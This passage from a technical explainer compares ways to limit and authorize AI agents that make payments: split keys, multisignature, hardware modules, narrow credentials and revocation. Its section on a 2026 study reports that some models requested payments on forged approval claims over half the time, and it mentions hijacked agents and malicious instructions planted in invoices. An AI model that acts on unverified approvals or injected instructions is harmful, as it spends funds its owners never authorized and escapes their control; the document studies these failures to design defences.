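How the rules combine determines which changes are dangerous. *AESP* (2026), a proposed protocol for agents that spend money, runs each request through eight checks under each of the agent's policies and approves it if any one policy permits it. Adding a policy can therefore only widen what the agent may do. If one policy allows $100 to a particular vendor and someone adds a temporary one that allows $5,000 to anybody, the agent can pay that vendor $5,000 despite the $100 limit. *AESP* requires human authorization for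 any change that broadens an agent's permissions. In the agent wallet made by Cobo, a digital-asset infrastructure provider, the most restrictive rule applies, so adding a rule is safe but removing one is dangerous. Either way, the company running the agent should require the key to loosen the rules but let a single person tighten them.

An example in *Provable Authority* combines these uses. An agent pays a routine invoice of $3,800 to an established vendor without anyone approving that particular payment. It then proposes to pay a new vendor $50,000. Because the amount exceeds $25,000, two people must approve the payment, and both must approve the same hash. The system checks the rules again after they approve, in case something has changed. The larger payment does not alter the agent's standing permissions, so the next proposal faces the same limits.

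Which requests go to people depends on what code can judge. According to *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026), a rules engine can determine whether a counterparty is on a list, an amount is under a cap or a type of asset is permitted. Judging whether an allowed counterparty is also appropriate takes interpretation. For example, a new supplier whose name differs by one letter from an old supplier's might pass every fixed rule if someone has added it to the list.

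### Withdrawing a mandate

If the agent starts behaving oddly on Tuesday, the company will want to stop it before its mandate expires on Friday. The holders cannot withdraw a signature they have already given. Refreshing their shares does not help, because the public key stays the same and the gate still accepts the old signature. Replacing the key would stop the agent, but it would also cancel every other mandate.

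The usual solution is to number each mandate and have the gate keep a list of cancelled numbers. The gate has to check the list before every payment and should refuse to pay if it cannot reach the list. Otherwise an attacker could use a cancelled mandate by cutting the gate's connection to the list.

Cancelling a mandate should be easier than granting one. A company can let any single holder suspend a mandate with a personal key and require two holders to restore it. This lets one malicious or nervous holder stop the agent's work, which a single holder of a 2-of-3 key could not otherwise do, but the other two can restart it within minutes. Cobo distinguishes freezing an agent, which is reversible and keeps the terms of its mandate, from revoking its access.

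In all twelve configurations that You and colleagues studied, revoking an authorization stopped a payment only if the revocation reached the blockchain first. Giving authorizations short lifetimes reduces this problem. The typical authorization in their sample had 296 seconds left when used, but 0.6% had more than 30 days left.

The spending limit therefore protects the company until someone notices. If the agent spreads 2,000 payments evenly over eight hours, it makes about 167 in 40 minutes. At $5,000 each, a hijacked agent would have spent about $830,000 before anyone intervened, and more if it sped up. A daily limit could cap that at $100,000.

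### Choosing k and n

The threshold affects the risk that a thief can use the key. A thief needs at least two shares to use a 2-of-3 key. If each holder independently has a 5% chance of having their share stolen this year, the chance that exactly two are stolen is 3 × 0.05² × 0.95, or about 0.7%. The chance that all three are stolen is small enough to ignore.

But holders often have something in common, such as a wallet program, a cloud account or an administrator who looks after all their laptops. Add a 2% chance that a failure of this kind exposes every share at once. The risk for the 2-of-3 key becomes

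0.02 + 0.98 × 0.007 = 0.027, or 2.7%.

Nearly three quarters of the total now comes from the common cause. The next table compares several keys under these assumptions. The last column gives the chance that too few shares remain to sign (a lockout) if each holder also has an independent 5% chance of losing their share.

| Key | Theft, independent causes only | Theft, with 2% common cause | Lockout |
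|---|---|---|---|
| One holder | 5% | 6.9% | 5% |
| 2-of-2 | 0.25% | 2.2% | 9.8% |
| 2-of-3 | 0.7% | 2.7% | 0.7% |
| 3-of-3 | 0.01% | 2.0% | 14% |
| 3-of-5 | 0.1% | 2.1% | 0.1% |

Moving from a 2-of-3 key to a 3-of-3 key makes independent theft almost sixty times less likely, but the overall risk of theft falls only from 2.7% to 2.0%, while the risk of a lockout rises from 0.7% to 14%. The cryptographers' association that lost its 2025 election result had chosen a 3-of-3 key. A 3-of-5 key keeps both risks low, but the company has to find five suitable holders.

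Reducing the common-cause risk may help more than moving to a 3-of-5 key. Halving it from 2% to 1% would lower the 2-of-3 key's overall risk to 1.7%, which is below the 3-of-5 key's overall risk when the common-cause risk is still 2%. The holders could use different devices and wallet programs, have different administrators, and look up invoices through separate systems. The same applies to automated holders. Two policy checkers that run the same AI model on the same invoice will probably be fooled by the same trick, so together they provide little more protection than one.

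Chainflip's losses in 2026 fit this pattern. If each of its 150 machines had an independent 5% chance of compromise, a thief would control seven or eight of them on average, and the chance of controlling 100 would be negligible. A shared weakness seems much more likely than 100 separate break-ins.

Refreshing the shares every week also reduces the risk from independent thefts, because a thief must then get two shares in the same week. If the company removes each intruder before the next refresh, the chance of a thief getting two shares that work together during the year falls from 0.7% to roughly 0.015%. Refreshing would not stop a malicious update that copies all three shares on the same afternoon.

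If the agent is a holder and has a 30% chance of being hijacked, while the other two holders stay at 5%, the independent risk for a 2-of-3 key rises from 0.7% to 3.1%. All these percentages are assumptions for comparison. A company will rarely know its actual figures, but it can usually tell which of its holders have something in common.

### What models do with invalid approvals

The gate matters mainly because AI agents don't reliably notice when they lack permission. Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested this with simulated office tasks in *Who Speaks, Who Authorizes, Who Acts?* In their example, an agent receives a message claiming that someone has approved a $100 expense. The agent can request the payment, ask for confirmation or do nothing, but it cannot see the official record that shows whether the claim is true.

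In one experiment, four models each faced 240 cases, drawn from 48 tasks, in which a false claim came with an invalid proof of approval. A program in front of the payment tool checked the proof, including who had signed it, what action it covered and whether it was still current.

| Model | Requested the action anyway | Gate carried it out |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.8% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0% | 0% |
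| Nemotron 3 Super | 52.1% | 0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 54.2% | 0% |

Two of the models made the request more than half the time, and the other two almost never did. Zhu and colleagues built the gate to reject every invalid proof, so the last column reflects the design rather than an experimental finding. The useful result is how often the gate had to block requests from some models, 257 times in total. When the models then saw the true record, they chose a safe alternative every time.

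The gate works only if every route to the protected action passes through its check, a property called complete mediation. A key governs only the actions that require it, so it would not restrain an agent that had found a saved card number or an administrator's password. Checks placed outside the gate have a similar weakness. The thief who robbed Chainflip in November 2026, for example, bypassed the network's procedure for requesting withdrawals.

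A gate also cannot check whether a properly signed claim is true. Zhu and colleagues tested this with Llama on 80 tasks, under rules that required one signer, two particular signers, or any two of three. False claims never led to an action when the number of compromised signers was below the threshold, and always did when it reached the threshold. This confirms how the mechanism works but is little evidence about models in general. Claude and Nemotron did not qualify for this part of the study, and the qualifying test excluded some models' answers merely for being cautious.

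Signed approvals did not help the models tell true claims from false ones either. In another experiment, authenticated messages that delegated authority made Claude and Nemotron 33 to 42 percentage points more likely to act on a false claim, and increased their likelihood of acting on a true one by about the same amount.

Under a 2-of-3 rule, Claude requested the action in only 0.8% of the cases where the claim was true. An agent this cautious would be safe but would leave nearly all the invoices unpaid. Zhu and colleagues call this a possible loss of usefulness, seen in one model in one setting. Their experiments concern groups of signers with separate credentials and do not involve verifiable secret sharing (VSS), but they are relevant to what any k-of-n approval can achieve, however the holders produce it.

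### Agent wallets in 2026

Several companies now sell or test products that combine split keys with spending rules. Most public information about these products comes from the companies themselves.

Sui's *Seal Design* describes Seal as a system for threshold decryption. A user encrypts data, and a group of key servers helps to decrypt it for anyone who satisfies a policy published on the Sui blockchain. The press, however, presented Seal MPC, a service on that blockchain, as a way for agents to sign payments. Bitcoinist, for example, reported in June 2026 that it lets agents carry out transactions without holding private keys.

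According to Ruby Nodes (2026), one of the operators, the main network's committee has eight named members, including Seal's developer, Mysten Labs, any five of whom can answer a request. Sui's *Introducing the Decentralized Seal Key Server, Now live on Testnet* explains that the operators of such a committee create the key with distributed key generation (DKG), and that new members can take over without changing the public key. The key therefore stays split for its whole life, but the committee uses it to unlock data.

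A developer could encrypt a payment key with Seal and write a policy that releases it to an agent under certain conditions. Once the agent has decrypted the key, it has the whole key and can sign anything, regardless of the policy.

Mysten Labs' *Programmable access for AI and Payments* advertises purchases within user-defined spending limits, but those limits need additional code. Sui's *Using Seal* explains that the servers evaluate a policy by simulating a transaction. A simulation changes nothing on the blockchain, so the policy cannot itself deduct a payment from a budget. A separate contract can track spending. OpenZeppelin's *Delegated Spending* shows how to build a vault on Sui whose owner grants expiring budgets to a delegate, though its example code is experimental and unaudited. MEXC's *Sui Launches Seal MPC Prototype for AI Payments Without Private Key Access* (2026), a reposted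 news article, describes the agent wallet as a test-network prototype that still needed security audits.

Anyone can read a Seal policy, which is an advantage over a private rulebook, but the owner of the policy's code can change it at any time if upgrades are enabled. The servers also rely on other machines, called full nodes, to check whether a request satisfies the policy. If five of the eight servers used the same full node, a fault in that node could affect all five, making the threshold less safe than it looks.

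Metaverse Post's *Cobo Introduces AI-Focused Agentic Wallet To Enable Secure Autonomous Blockchain Transactions* reports on a product that signs payments. In Cobo's MPC model, separate parties hold shares of the key, and the agent never has the full key. All the parties in a key group must cooperate to sign. When the owner pairs the wallet with an app, the owner's device generates key shares.

Cobo's version of a mandate is the pact. According to Cobo's *What is a pact*, the agent proposes its intent, a plan, limits and conditions for finishing the job, and the owner can edit, approve or reject the proposal. After approval, transactions within the limits run automatically. Those above an approval threshold wait for the owner and expire if the owner does not respond in time. A hard limit blocks a transaction outright.

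Cobo describes the split key as "a mathematical guarantee, not a software promise". That is a fair description of the key, assuming the code is correct and the parties are independent, but it does not apply to the pact. When a payment runs automatically, the owner makes no decision about it, and a program restrains the agent by comparing the payment with the limits. An owner who wants more than that can use the mode in which the user must authorize each transaction, which takes longer, as already described.

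Google's product is the furthest from general use. Mint (2026) reports that Google showed its Multi-Party Computation service for banks at an event on October 28, 2026, and plans a commercial release in early 2027. Google has not named the institutions testing it. A bank could keep one share on Google Cloud, one on its own servers and one with another cloud company, which is a sensible way to avoid a single failure affecting all three. Before a signature, Google's Confidential Space, a protected computing environment, checks the transaction against rules such as approved addresses and sign-off by several departments. Google says it cannot read the key material.

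The report does not describe the service as a product for AI agents, though a bank could presumably apply the same rules to one. Google Cloud had already described the idea in an earlier post, in which holders sign jointly without revealing their shares to one another or to the platform's operator, with every action logged for later audit. If three separate companies really do hold the shares of the bank's key, the bank needs to trust Google less with the key. It still has to trust the environment that checks the rules, unless the holders outside Google check each transaction themselves before they sign.

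## Other ways to require several approvals

The company with the invoice agent wants two of three people to approve a risky payment. Instead of splitting an authorization key among them, it can give each person a separate key, keep one key in a device that counts approvals, or give the agent credentials with narrow permissions and ask people to approve only the exceptions. A more recent proposal combines separate keys with shared secrets.

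### A key for each approver

In multisignature approval, Ana, Ben and Cleo each create an ordinary key pair. The enforcement gate stores all three public keys and the rule that a payment needs two valid signatures. Ana signs the request at ten, Ben signs it at noon, and the gate checks both signatures and pays. Nobody has to run a key generation protocol, exchange nonces or wait for another approver to come online.

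*Threshold Signatures with Private Accountability* (Boneh and Komlo) calls this the trivial scheme and notes that it is widely used, for example in Bitcoin. The total signature size and checking time grow with the number of signatures. Two Ed25519 signatures take 128 bytes instead of 64 and twice as long to check, a difference too small for a company to notice.

A thief who steals two of the three keys can approve anything, just as a thief with two shares of a 2-of-3 key can. Separate keys can't be refreshed the way shares can, so a key stolen in January still works with one stolen in November. The company can replace the keys on a schedule, but it then has to update every gate that stores them.

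Multisignature approval handles departures better than a split key. Once the gate deletes Ben's public key, any copy he kept of the private key is useless. With a split key, Ben and another former holder could still sign if they had kept shares from the same period. For a company that changes staff more often than gates, this advantage may matter more than the ability to refresh shares.

The main drawback is that the verifier has to implement the policy. This takes a few lines of code in the company's own gate, but a bank or a blockchain contract that accepts only one public key cannot count signatures. A company with forty gates has to update all of them when Ben leaves, and any gate it overlooks will still accept his signature. The list of approvers also needs protection, because anyone who can edit it can add themselves. The gate could require two current approvers to sign each change.

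Separate signatures also reveal the company's approval process to anyone who can read them. On a public blockchain, everyone can see the threshold and who signed. Boneh and Komlo give the example of several machines that share a web server's key. The server's operator may not want attackers to know how many machines they need to break into, or which ones are online.

### Finding out who signed

After a fraudulent payment, the company will want to know who approved it. It can tell from separate signatures, but not from an ordinary threshold signature.

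In the earlier signing example, holders 1 and 2 used the nonces 5 and 9 and produced the signature R = 8 and z = 9. Suppose holders 1 and 3 had signed the same request instead, with the nonces 1 and 2. Their weighted shares are 4 and 3, and the challenge is again 4, so their partial results would have been

1 + 4 × 4 = 17, or 6, and 2 + 4 × 3 = 14, or 3, modulo 11.

These also add up to 9, and R would again have been 2 × 4 = 8. The finished signature depends only on the key, the challenge and the sum of the nonces, so even someone with unlimited computing power could not tell from it which pair signed.

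The coordinator sees the partial results, so the company can keep a log of who took part, and each holder can sign the log entry with a personal key. This works as long as every signature passes through the coordinator. A thief who combines stolen shares on another machine, as the Chainflip attacker apparently did, leaves no entry in the log.

Boneh and Komlo designed a type of threshold signature that hides the signers from the public but not from an investigator. In outline, the signers first make a signature that identifies them, such as a pair of ordinary signatures. They then encrypt it and attach a zero-knowledge proof that the ciphertext contains enough valid signatures. Anyone can check the proof, but only someone with a secret tracing key can decrypt the signatures and see who made them. If an attacker compromises machines that share a web server's key and uses it to run a rogue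 server, the web server's operator can trace the rogue server's signatures to those machines.

The general construction is slow, so Boneh and Komlo also built two faster versions from Schnorr signatures. For three holders, the simpler one produces signatures of 7 group elements and 11 exponents. At 32 bytes each, these total 576 bytes, nine times the size of an ordinary Schnorr signature. The size is a minor problem, but the gate also needs new code to check the proof, so the scheme loses the main practical advantage of a threshold signature, compatibility with existing verifiers. A company that controls its own gate can get attribution more easily from separate signatures.

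Anyone with the tracing key can identify signers at any time. *Threshold Signatures with Private Accountability via Secretly Designated Witnesses* criticises this lack of restraint and adds hidden witnesses to the process. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2023) propose a decentralized version in *Decentralized Threshold Signatures with Dynamically Private Accountability*. Boneh and Komlo mention another option, splitting the tracing key among several parties, which would be a sensible use of VSS.

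### One key in a guarded device

A hardware security module (HSM) is a tamper-resistant device that keeps a private key inside and signs with it on request. The company can program one to sign a payment only after it has verified ordinary signatures from two of the three approvers. The gate then receives a single ordinary signature, and the device's log records who approved the payment. When Ben leaves, the company only has to update the device, not the gates.

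Porechna describes this as existing practice among companies that look after digital assets. She points out that a thief with two approver keys can still get a request approved, and that an attacker who takes over the device doesn't need any approvals. A split key has no such single point of failure. However, the device's rules can be more flexible, such as requiring Cleo's approval for payments above $5,000, which a gate cannot do with one 2-of-3 key.

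A device can also break, so the company needs a backup of the key that is as well protected as the device. One well-known solution protects the root key-signing key of DNSSEC, an extension of the internet's naming system. The naming system translates names such as example.com into network addresses, and DNSSEC adds signatures so that computers can detect forged answers. The signatures form a chain that starts with the root key, which its operator, IANA, keeps in HSMs and uses in formal ceremonies.

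According to BTW Media's *DNSSEC Key Rollover and the Governance of Irreversible Mistakes*, normal use of the key requires credentials from three of seven Crypto Officers. Recovering certain master material requires five of seven Recovery Key Share Holders. Other people control access to the safes and the hardware. IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Procedure* (2024) also provides for internal and external witnesses.

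The officers' credentials unlock the device but are not shares of the signing key. The recovery holders have shares of a different key, the Storage Master Key, which protects the backups. IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy* (2025) lists the Storage Master Key as critical. IANA could use the signing key with up to four officers missing, but could not recover a backup if more than two recovery holders were missing. The stricter threshold for recovery makes sense because three officers can do nothing without the device in its safe, while someone with enough recovery shares and a copy of the backup might be able to rebuild the signing key elsewhere.

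Hardware also ties the key to a manufacturer. In April 2023, IANA announced that the maker of its HSMs was leaving the business. According to the notice, which *DNS Security and Key Ceremonies* reproduces, the devices could not move a private key to another vendor's product. ICANN's *Proposal for Root Zone KSK Algorithm Rollover* (2026) explains that IANA has since installed Thales devices to hold the next root key.

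The holders of a split key could have moved it to new machines by resharing. An owner who cannot move a key has to replace it and update every verifier. Replacing the root key means updating computers all over the world, while a company with one gate only has to change one stored public key.

### Does an inspected device need verifiable shares?

When an HSM splits a backup key, the HSM is the dealer. Witnesses can check who enters the room, compare serial numbers and read the screen, but they cannot see whether the device writes valid shares to the cards.

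Witnesses can check the cards by restoring the key. Suppose an HSM splits the toy key, 7, among three cards. The witnesses load cards 1 and 2 into a second device, which rebuilds the key and signs a test message. They erase the second device and repeat the test with cards 1 and 3. If both signatures match the public key 13, both restorations gave 7. The line through cards 1 and 2 and the line through cards 1 and 3 then agree at position 0 and at card 1's position, so they are the same line and all three cards are good.

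In general, n − k + 1 restorations are enough if they have k − 1 cards in common. A 5-of-7 backup needs three restorations, each using cards 1 to 4 plus a different one of cards 5, 6 and 7. Assuming the second device is honest, these tests establish the same consistency as VSS.

VSS would let the holders test their shares without rebuilding the key. The dealing device would publish the commitments 13 and 8, and each holder would check their own card against them. They could repeat the check a year later, without a meeting, to make sure the card still works. The check requires a card or a trusted reader that can compute 2^share without revealing the share. If the backup key is used only for encryption, it has no public key to compare with the first commitment, so the holders would still need one test restoration to confirm that the device split the right key.

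VSS makes the backup easier to check, but neither method detects a device that deals valid shares and secretly keeps a copy of the key, or one that generates keys its maker can predict. When the dealer is an HSM, these risks are more serious than invalid shares, and the company has to rely on certification and inspection to reduce them.

### Narrow credentials and approval for exceptions

Much of the danger from an agent comes from credentials that permit too much for too long. Many agents use access tokens or API keys, which work for anyone who has a copy. *Agent Authenticator* (Ganesan, 2026) cites a 2025 attack in which malicious software packages collected 2,349 credentials from 1,079 developers' machines. It also cites a survey of 5,205 servers that connect agents to tools. Of these, 53% relied on fixed keys or personal tokens, and only 8.5% used OAuth, a common protocol for giving a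 program limited access on a user's behalf.

Ganesan's design adapts passkeys, the key pairs that let people log in to websites with a fingerprint or a PIN. A separate program, the authenticator, keeps the agent's keys in secure hardware, with a different key for each service. The agent can request a signature but never has a key. The software that runs the agent reads the service's address from the live connection, so a malicious instruction in an invoice cannot make the authenticator sign for a fake bank.

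To let the agent pay invoices, Ana signs a mandate with her own passkey. The mandate lists the services the agent may use and the actions it may take, sets an expiry time, and specifies which actions need fresh approval. The authenticator signs a $3,800 payment that falls within the mandate without fresh approval. For a $50,000 payment, it sends a summary to Ana's phone, and her passkey signs a hash covering that particular action. The bank verifies both signatures, the mandate, and a counter used to detect cloned keys. It then issues a short-lived token that works only with the agent's key.

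Ganesan describes a single human approver. To require two of three approvers, the bank would also have to request a second person's passkey signature, which amounts to multisignature approval. His design mainly helps by leaving a thief much less to steal between approvals. An attacker who hijacks the agent can still do anything the mandate allows, and one with administrator rights on the machine can defeat the check on which program is requesting a signature.

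Ganesan judges that the design would have blocked or contained five recent attacks, including the one on developers' machines. He bases this on published accounts and has not built a full implementation.

Short token lifetimes also give less protection against a fast agent than against a person. An agent that makes ten requests a second can make 3,000 in the five minutes before its token expires. *Authorization Propagation in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (Tallam, 2026) cites work by Parakhin that instead limits how many times a token can be used, so the possible damage no longer depends on the agent's speed.

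The company also has to decide which actions need approval. Fixed rules are safer than leaving the decision to a model. Tallam cites an evaluation on deliberately ambiguous cases, in which the permission system in Claude Code, a coding agent, missed 81% of the actions it should have caught. She also describes a delegation protocol that sent 6.1% of actions to a human. At that rate, an agent making 2,000 payments a day would generate 122 requests. If two approvers each spent 30 seconds on every request, each would spend about an hour a day on them.

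OAuth already has specifications that such credentials can use for describing permissions in detail, exchanging one token for another, and binding a token to a key, but the standards written for agents are less settled. Ganesan lists several Internet Engineering Task Force drafts, including one that lets a company's login system decide which applications an agent can reach. Providers of these login systems have adopted that draft, though it is still unfinished.

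The US government's work is at an earlier stage. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026) is a concept paper from NCCoE, a cybersecurity centre at NIST. When it appeared in February, NIST (2026) asked for comments on how to authorize and audit agents, among other questions. The project's web page, *Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, now summarizes the comments but leaves the project's scope open. A company that wants to limit its agent in 2026 cannot wait for this project to produce a guide.

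### Proving that a request follows the rules

A gate that checks a payment against a policy normally needs all the information the policy depends on. This is a problem if the gate belongs to someone else. For example, a supplier's bank might need to know that a payment is within a company's credit limit, while the company wants to keep the limit secret.

*Cryptographically verifiable authorization for autonomous AI agents* (Llambí-Morillas and Fernández-Fernández, 2026) proposes that the agent send a zero-knowledge proof with its request. In the prototype, the gate receives the agent's identifier, a hash of its plan, a one-time number and a time. The proof is meant to show that the agent has the secret behind its identifier, that the hash belongs to its plan, and that the plan and some private data satisfy the policy. The gate separately checks that nobody has used the one-time number before.

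The prototype expresses the check as 531 equations, called constraints. Llambí-Morillas and Fernández-Fernández ran it 20 times on a desktop computer.

| Step | Average time or size |
|---|---|
| Preparing the private data | 62 milliseconds |
| Creating the proof | 352 milliseconds |
| Verifying the proof | 309 milliseconds |
| Size of the proof | 805 bytes |

The times include starting the software for each step, so a program that kept running would be faster. Even at these speeds, 2,000 payments a day would take only 24 minutes of computing.

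A complete version would probably require more computation. Computing a SHA-256 hash within such a proof normally takes over 20,000 constraints. The prototype has only 531, so it probably accepts the hash of the plan without recomputing it. If so, a dishonest agent could prove that a $3,800 payment satisfies the policy and attach the hash of a $38,000 payment.

The proof system also needs a trusted setup and would not withstand an attack by a quantum computer. Changing the policy means building a new set of constraints. Llambí-Morillas and Fernández-Fernández stress that a valid proof does not show that the agent then carries out the action it described. The company's gate avoids that problem because it makes the payment itself.

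A policy proof shows that two people approved something only if the policy requires their signatures and the proof checks them. If the company owns the gate and the gate has access to the invoice, it is simpler for the gate to apply the policy directly.

### Signatures with a one-time seal

The dual gate, which Porechna's company proposed in a preprint in July 2026, tries to stop a thief who has stolen two signing keys. The approvers sign each request with separate keys, as in multisignature approval, but they also hold shares of two secret numbers, k1 and k2. They create these numbers jointly with VSS, so nobody ever knows either one. Hashing the request gives a number x, and the approvers' shares produce a seal,

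k1·x + k2.

The company's gate checks both the signatures and the seal.

In the toy example, let k1 be 7 and k2 be 4, shared with the same two lines as in the example of Pedersen's scheme. Holder 1 has the shares 10 and 10, and holder 2 has 2 and 5. If x is 4, holder 1 computes 10 × 4 + 10 = 50, or 6 modulo 11, and holder 2 computes 2 × 4 + 5 = 13, or 2. Combining these with the usual weights gives

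2 × 6 − 2 = 10, which is also 7 × 4 + 4 modulo 11.

The gate doesn't have k1 or k2, so it can't compute the seal in advance. Each holder therefore sends an opening, which consists of their two shares and a random number called a salt. The gate hashes the opening and compares the result with a hash it stored during setup. If the hashes match, the gate repeats the holders' arithmetic and combines the results into the seal.

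Each pair of secrets, called a slot, can authorize only one payment. Once holders 1 and 2 send their openings, anyone who sees them can combine the shares and recover both secrets. Even if the holders kept their shares hidden, two seals from the same slot would reveal both secrets, because the seals would be two points on a line with slope k1. The gate therefore marks a slot as used when it accepts a payment. Reusing a slot exposes only that slot's secrets, whereas reusing a nonce in an ordinary signature exposes the signing key.

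The approvers can prepare slots in bulk. Porechna estimates that with 20 members and 10,000 slots, each member would send about 12 megabytes. At 20 risky payments a day, 10,000 slots would last 500 days.

To approve a payment alone, a thief needs the signing keys of two approvers and those same approvers' openings for an unused slot. Requiring both helps only if each approver stores the signing key and openings separately, for example with the key in secure hardware and the openings on a server. If Ana keeps both on her phone, a thief who takes over the phone gets both.

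The protection has a gap between approval and payment. Suppose a thief has the signing keys of holders 1 and 2 but none of their openings. The two holders approve an invoice, and the thief intercepts their messages, which contain the openings, before they reach the gate. The thief can attach the openings to a different payment, sign it with the stolen keys and submit it first, and the gate will accept it.

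Porechna points out this weakness and limits her guarantee to slots on which no holder with a stolen key has approved anything. She advises freezing the affected slots after discovering a theft. But an undetected thief only has to wait for the next payment, and her security model assumes that attackers can read and delay messages. Encrypting the approvals on their way to the gate would prevent the interception, but the gate would then need its own secret key, which the design is meant to avoid.

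A simple two-of-three rule may not need shared secrets. The gate accepts any two valid signatures with valid openings, and Porechna's proof against forgery doesn't rely on the shares lying on a line. If each approver kept a list of random one-time codes and the gate stored their hashes, a thief would seem to face the same obstacle without VSS. The shared secrets could be useful for the more complex policies Porechna suggests, such as a spending limit whose running total no single approver can read, but her security analysis covers only the basic seal.

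The dual gate makes it easier to prepare for quantum computers than a threshold signature does. Approvers can switch to quantum-resistant signatures one at a time, although a payment approved with even one older key has only the older level of protection. Multisignature approval has the same advantage.

### The options side by side

The table compares these four arrangements with a split key for a two-of-three rule. The column for narrow credentials assumes that the service requires two people's passkeys for risky payments. The table has no column for a policy proof because one could accompany any of the five arrangements.

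| | Split key with threshold signature | Separate signatures | Key in a device | Narrow credentials | Dual gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What a thief needs | two shares from the same period | any two keys | two approver keys, or control of the device | control of the agent for routine payments; two passkeys for risky ones | two keys and the matching openings |
| One approver loses a key or share | the other two sign and repair the share | the other two sign; the company registers a new key | the same; a lost device needs a backup | the other two approve; the company registers a new passkey | the other two sign; the approver needs a new key or new slots |
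| Replacing an approver | reshare; old shares remain dangerous | update every gate; the old key stops working | update the device; the old key stops working | cancel the passkey and any mandates it signed | update the gate and issue new slots |
| Who approved? | hidden, unless the holders keep signed logs | visible in the signatures | recorded in the device's log | visible in the passkey signatures | visible to the gate |
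| Existing verifiers | work unchanged | must be able to count signatures | work unchanged | some accept OAuth tokens; the full design needs new checks | need new code |
| Moving to post-quantum signatures | needs a new threshold scheme, most of them still experimental | replace each key | new firmware and a new key | new keys, once devices and services support them | replace each approver's key; the seal can stay |
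| Effort | high | low | moderate, plus hardware and ceremonies | moderate with existing OAuth tools; high for the full design | high |
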